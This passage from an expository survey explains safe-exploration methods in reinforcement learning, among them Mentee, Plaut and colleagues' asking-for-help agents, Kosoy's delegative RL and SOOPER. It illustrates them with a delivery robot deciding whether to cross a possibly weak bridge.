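Mentee has weights for possible world models and for possible mentor policies. The *information gain* from a period of watching is the KL divergence between its weights afterwards and its weights before. Mentee can't know this in advance, but it can calculate the average it expects. At each step it defers with probability

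$$p=\sum_{m\ge 1}\sum_{k=0}^{m-1}\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)}\min\Big\{1,\frac{\eta}{m}\,G_{m,k}\Big\}$$

Here $G_{m,k}$ is the gain that Mentee expected, $k$ steps ago, from letting the mentor act for $m$ steps. The constant $\eta$ sets how readily Mentee defers. The formula includes every length $m$ because some lessons take many steps, such as a detour whose benefit comes only at the end. Mentee decides afresh at every step whether to defer, so the formula also includes past estimates, which keep the probability of deferring up long enough to complete the lesson.

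Suppose the clear-road, traffic and weak-bridge models have weights of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, so the robot takes the valley when it chooses for itself. It assigns equal probability to its mentor taking the hill every morning and taking the valley every morning. Watching the mentor for one morning would reveal which, providing 1 bit of information. Suppose that if the mentor takes the hill, the trip also reveals which world model is right, adding 1.49 bits. The expected gain is 1.74 bits, and longer handovers would add nothing. With $\eta = 0.1$, the robot defers to the mentor on about 11% of mornings.

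Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent defers to its mentor when the mentor might earn more reward than it can, and the Golden Handcuffs agent also hands control to its mentor at random. Mentee defers only when it expects to learn something, whether or not the knowledge would raise its reward.

Like Cohen and Hutter's agent, Mentee is guaranteed in the limit to have a probability of deferring that goes to 0 and a policy whose value at least matches the mentor's. The first guarantee holds because Mentee's starting weights have finite entropy, so it can gain only a finite amount of information. If its probability of deferring kept rising back above some fixed level, its expected total gain would be infinite. The second follows because an agent with nothing left to learn from watching the mentor must already predict the results of the mentor's policy correctly, and would switch to that policy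 if it were better than its own.

Both proofs assume that the true environment and the true mentor are among Mentee's models. They also don't show that Mentee is safe overall, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge. Mentee leaves exploration to the mentor but otherwise maximises expected reward, so it can end up in a disaster to which it assigned a low probability. With the robot's original weights, for example, Mentee would take the hill road whenever it chose for itself.

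In a test on a 10-by-10 grid, an agent that entered a trap received a reward of −30 at every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee got more reward than its mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on 6.7% of steps.

### Using similarity instead of a world model

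The agent in Plaut, Zhu and Russell's *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) has no world model. At each step it sees a situation $x$ and either acts or asks the mentor what to do. It never observes $\mu(x,a)$, the probability that action $a$ avoids catastrophe in that situation. The agent aims to avoid catastrophe over $T$ steps almost as reliably as the mentor would, while asking on a shrinking share of steps.

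The agent relies on *local generalization*, the assumption that what the mentor does in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one:

$$\big|\mu(x,\pi^m(x))-\mu(x,\pi^m(x'))\big|\le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

This isn't enough by itself. Suppose situations are points on a line divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other carries a risk of catastrophe of at most 1 in 20,000. The safe action varies at random between sections. Over a million steps, an agent that asks the mentor 1,000 times gets no answer in at least 9,000 sections and has to guess there. It will be wrong on about 450,000 steps, at an average risk of 1 in 40,000. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000, although the mentor is never in danger.

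Plaut and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If the share of steps on which an agent asks its mentor for help shrinks toward zero, then in the worst case its chance of avoiding catastrophe falls to nearly 100 percentage points below the mentor's.

The solution is to assume that the mentor follows a simple enough rule. The agent must know a class of policies that includes the mentor's and has a limited ability to fit arbitrary patterns of choices. One measure of that ability is the *VC dimension*, the size of the largest set of situations for which the class contains a policy for every way of assigning two actions to them. For example, the class of rules "take the hill road if the load is below some limit" has a VC dimension of 1. Its rules allow either choice for a single load, but none of them sends a heavy load over the hill and a lighter one through the valley. The situations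 the agent meets also mustn't be too concentrated in a few places, unless the class satisfies a stricter condition.

The algorithm learns to predict the mentor's choices and normally follows its prediction. Before acting, it checks whether it has seen the mentor take the same action in a similar enough situation, and asks the mentor if it hasn't. Learning keeps the number of wrong predictions low, and the similarity check keeps each one from being very dangerous. As $T$ grows, the agent's total extra risk of catastrophe goes to zero.

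In their 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues extend this to environments where actions have irreversible effects and the agent also has to earn reward. They compare the agent with a mentor who starts from the same state and then acts independently. If a robot wrecks itself in its second week, this comparison therefore includes the full loss, which the guarantees for Mentee and for Cohen and Hutter's agent would leave out.

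The proof assumes that an action the mentor takes in one state would have similar effects in a nearby state. At worst, a departure from the mentor's behaviour loses all the reward available over the agent's life. If the expected number of harmful departures over 10,000 steps is 0.01, the expected loss is at most about 100 points out of a possible 10,000. By the earlier safety result, the expected number of harmful departures shrinks as the number of steps $T$ grows, so the average loss per step goes to zero.

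The number of questions is a practical obstacle. Ignoring constants, it grows like $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, where $T$ is the number of steps and $n$ is the number of features that describe a situation. Over a million steps, that is about 32,000 questions with one feature and 530,000 with ten.

These results require a measure of similarity instead of a realizable world model, but they still require the mentor's policy to be in the agent's class. They also assume that the agent observes the full state and measures distances perfectly. A robot without a weight sensor would take a heavy load onto the weak bridge without asking, because it would follow the mentor's example from a morning when the load was light. The agent learns only from the mentor's answers, so it never tests whether an action the mentor rejects would be better.

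### Delegating when an action might be a trap

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) shows how an agent can learn to outperform its mentor without trying dangerous actions. The mentor must be "sane", meaning it never takes an action that ruins long-term value and always has at least a small probability of taking the best one.

The agent considers a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the world and the mentor. At intervals it draws a hypothesis at random, according to their weights, and follows the best policy under that hypothesis. But it takes an action only if the mentor might take that action under every hypothesis still on the list, and otherwise it delegates to the mentor.

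Suppose the robot has two hypotheses. Under the first, the bridge is sound, the hill road across it is the best route, and the mentor takes that road on 5% of mornings. Under the second, the bridge is weak and the mentor never crosses it. When the robot draws the first hypothesis, its best plan is to cross, but the second hypothesis rules this out, so the robot delegates to the mentor. A single crossing by the mentor refutes the second hypothesis. From then on, the robot takes the hill road every morning, although the mentor rarely does.

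If the mentor keeps choosing the valley, the robot becomes more confident that the bridge is weak. Starting from even odds, 90 such choices in a row would lower the weight of the sound-bridge hypothesis below 1%. Cohen and Hutter's agent can't learn about the world from its mentor's choices in this way. But the robot's conclusion depends on its assumption about the mentor. If the mentor avoids a sound bridge out of habit, the robot mistakes that habit for evidence of danger.

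Kosoy bounds both the loss and the number of delegations. If the agent's planning horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, becomes 16 times as long, the bound on its average loss halves and the bound on its delegations only doubles. Both bounds require the true hypothesis to be on the agent's list of hypotheses, and they grow quickly with the list's length. The proof covers only finite numbers of states and actions.

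In an earlier version that Kosoy published online, the agent delegates to the mentor when every action has too high an expected loss. A reader objected that if some risk of a vast loss always remains, the agent will always prefer to delegate. Kosoy replied that the loss can't be infinite, because rewards are bounded and discounted. Delegating also loses some reward, since the mentor often misses the best action.

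For example, suppose a trap would lose the agent 10,000 points and the agent gives it a probability of one in a million. The expected loss from acting is then 0.01 points. If the mentor takes the best action only half the time and otherwise earns nothing, asking loses 0.5 points on average, so the agent acts. This answers the objection for losses of that size, but if the trap would lose the agent 100 million points, the expected loss would be 100 points and the agent would ask. Ebtekar and Cohen's agent has the same difficulty when its designers raise $L$ to cover more kinds of catastrophe.

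### Being pessimistic about only some questions

Cohen has suggested making an agent pessimistic about selected questions and neutral about the rest. For example, an assistant given examples of truths and lies could assume the worst about whether its next sentence is a lie, but accept ordinary risks on harmless matters.

For the delivery robot, the obvious choice is pessimism about damage and neutrality about delays. Suppose an engineer inspects the bridge and finds it sound. That leaves the clear-road and traffic models, with weights of about 0.85 and 0.15. A robot that is pessimistic about everything, with $\beta = 0.9$, still stays in the valley because the hill's worst case is 0.5. A robot that is neutral about delays expects 0.84 on average, so it takes the hill and finds out about the traffic. Without the inspection, this second robot would still avoid the bridge if the weak-bridge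 model were among those it considered.

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, built a related system called SOOPER. Its designers specify a safety cost separately from the reward, set a budget $d$ for the total expected cost, and provide a cautious policy to fall back on. SOOPER takes action $a_t$ only if

$$c_{<t}+\gamma^t\,Q_c(s_t,a_t)<d$$

where $c_{<t}$ is the discounted cost so far. $Q_c$ is a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the action and then following the cautious policy. Suppose the budget is 10 and the robot has already used 4. If the discounted estimate of further cost is 3 plus an uncertainty penalty of 2, the total is 9 and the robot goes ahead. If the penalty is 4, the total is 11 and the cautious policy takes over.

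When SOOPER plans for reward, it adds a bonus for the same uncertainty. This encourages it to try unfamiliar actions, as long as their worst-case cost fits the budget. SOOPER can also practise risky behaviour in its learned world model before acting in reality.

Wendl and colleagues tested the method on a remote-controlled race car that had to drive around three tyres. Over five training runs, the method roughly doubled the reward of its starting policy and stayed within its cost limit. In simulated tasks, it was the only method tested that stayed within the limit every time.

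The guarantee assumes that the cautious policy is safe and that the model's uncertainty estimates are reliable. In practice, those estimates measure how much an ensemble of networks disagrees, so they can't detect an error that all the networks share. Training also consists of separate runs with a reset between them, so the method doesn't yet cover a robot that must learn in a single run.

In both proposals, people decide which dangers count. Cohen and Hutter's theorem protects against unprecedented events without requiring anyone to name them, but their approach also discourages harmless novelty. Listing specific dangers makes the agent less timid, but the list may be incomplete. Suppose SOOPER's cost function counted collisions but not wear on bridges. The agent would at first be wary of crossing a bridge whose behaviour it couldn't predict. Once it could predict the wear accurately, it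 would ignore the damage when deciding whether to cross.

### Collecting evidence without a mentor

A mentor may not be available, so *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that can only act or abstain. If the agent abstains, it earns no reward and learns nothing. Acting earns a reward in one familiar situation, and the reward changes by at most a fixed amount per unit of distance from that situation.

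Suppose an agent earns a reward of 0.5 for crossing a bridge with a 10 kg load, and each extra kilogram changes the reward by at most 0.1. It would earn at least 0.4 if it tested 11 kg, but could earn −98.5 if it tested 1,000 kg. The agent can therefore limit the damage by testing only loads close to 10 kg.

This works only if such loads come up. Liaw and Plaut prove that if every situation is very far from the familiar one, no strategy can guarantee that the average loss goes to zero. An agent that always abstains misses a steady reward if acting was safe all along, but an agent that tests even once may lose as much as all that reward if acting was unsafe. When situations come from a fixed distribution, their cautious algorithm makes the average loss go to zero, though it needs far more data as the number of features grows. The assumption of gradual change is also doubtful for bridges, which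 may carry 499 kg without trouble and collapse at 500.

In *Escaping Offline Pessimism*, Roknilamouki, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) separate collecting data from learning. They train a fixed policy in a simulator to do its ordinary task and also travel along the edge of the region the simulator models well. Engineers can test the policy before deployment and later use its data to improve the simulator or train a new policy.

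Rewarding the agent only for being near the edge fails, because it goes there and stops. The researchers therefore add a reward for movement. If we picture uncertainty as height on a map, one part of the reward draws the agent to a chosen contour line and the other rewards it for moving along that line. This worked in a two-dimensional navigation task where the researchers supplied the correct uncertainty map. A real agent would have to estimate the map, and if it underestimated the uncertainty, it could move into danger.

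Simulators avoid physical risk, but a simulated bridge collapses only if the simulator's designers or the data have given it that weakness. An agent could also explore safer real environments. Cohen and colleagues compare this to parenting, in which adults try to keep a child's surroundings safe enough that a child who explores them may break an arm but not its neck. The child then has to apply what it has learned where mistakes are more serious.

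| Approach | Who takes the risk | What the agent observes | What can stay unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trying everything | the agent and anyone nearby | results of its own actions | whatever it can no longer reach after an accident |
| Mentee | the mentor when exploring, the agent otherwise | results of both their actions | actions that neither takes |
| Asking in unfamiliar situations | mostly the mentor | the mentor's choices and the states it reaches | whether a rejected action would have been better |
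| Delegating possible traps | mostly the mentor | the mentor's choices and the results of both their actions | actions the mentor never takes |
| SOOPER | the agent, within a cost budget | results of uncertain actions that fit the budget | actions that look too costly |
| Acting or abstaining | the agent, near familiar situations | results when it acts | results in distant situations |
| Testing in a simulator | nobody, until deployment | simulated results | dangers missing from the simulator |

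### Where the mentor stops

Even Mentee can't learn about the bridge from a mentor who never crosses it. It estimates how much it would learn from watching the mentor do what it expects the mentor to do, so once it is sure the mentor will take the valley, that estimate is zero, however little it knows about the hill.

Somebody could give the robot the observation it needs by asking the mentor to cross the bridge. But if the mentor has never crossed with a full load either, it may know no more about the danger than the robot does.
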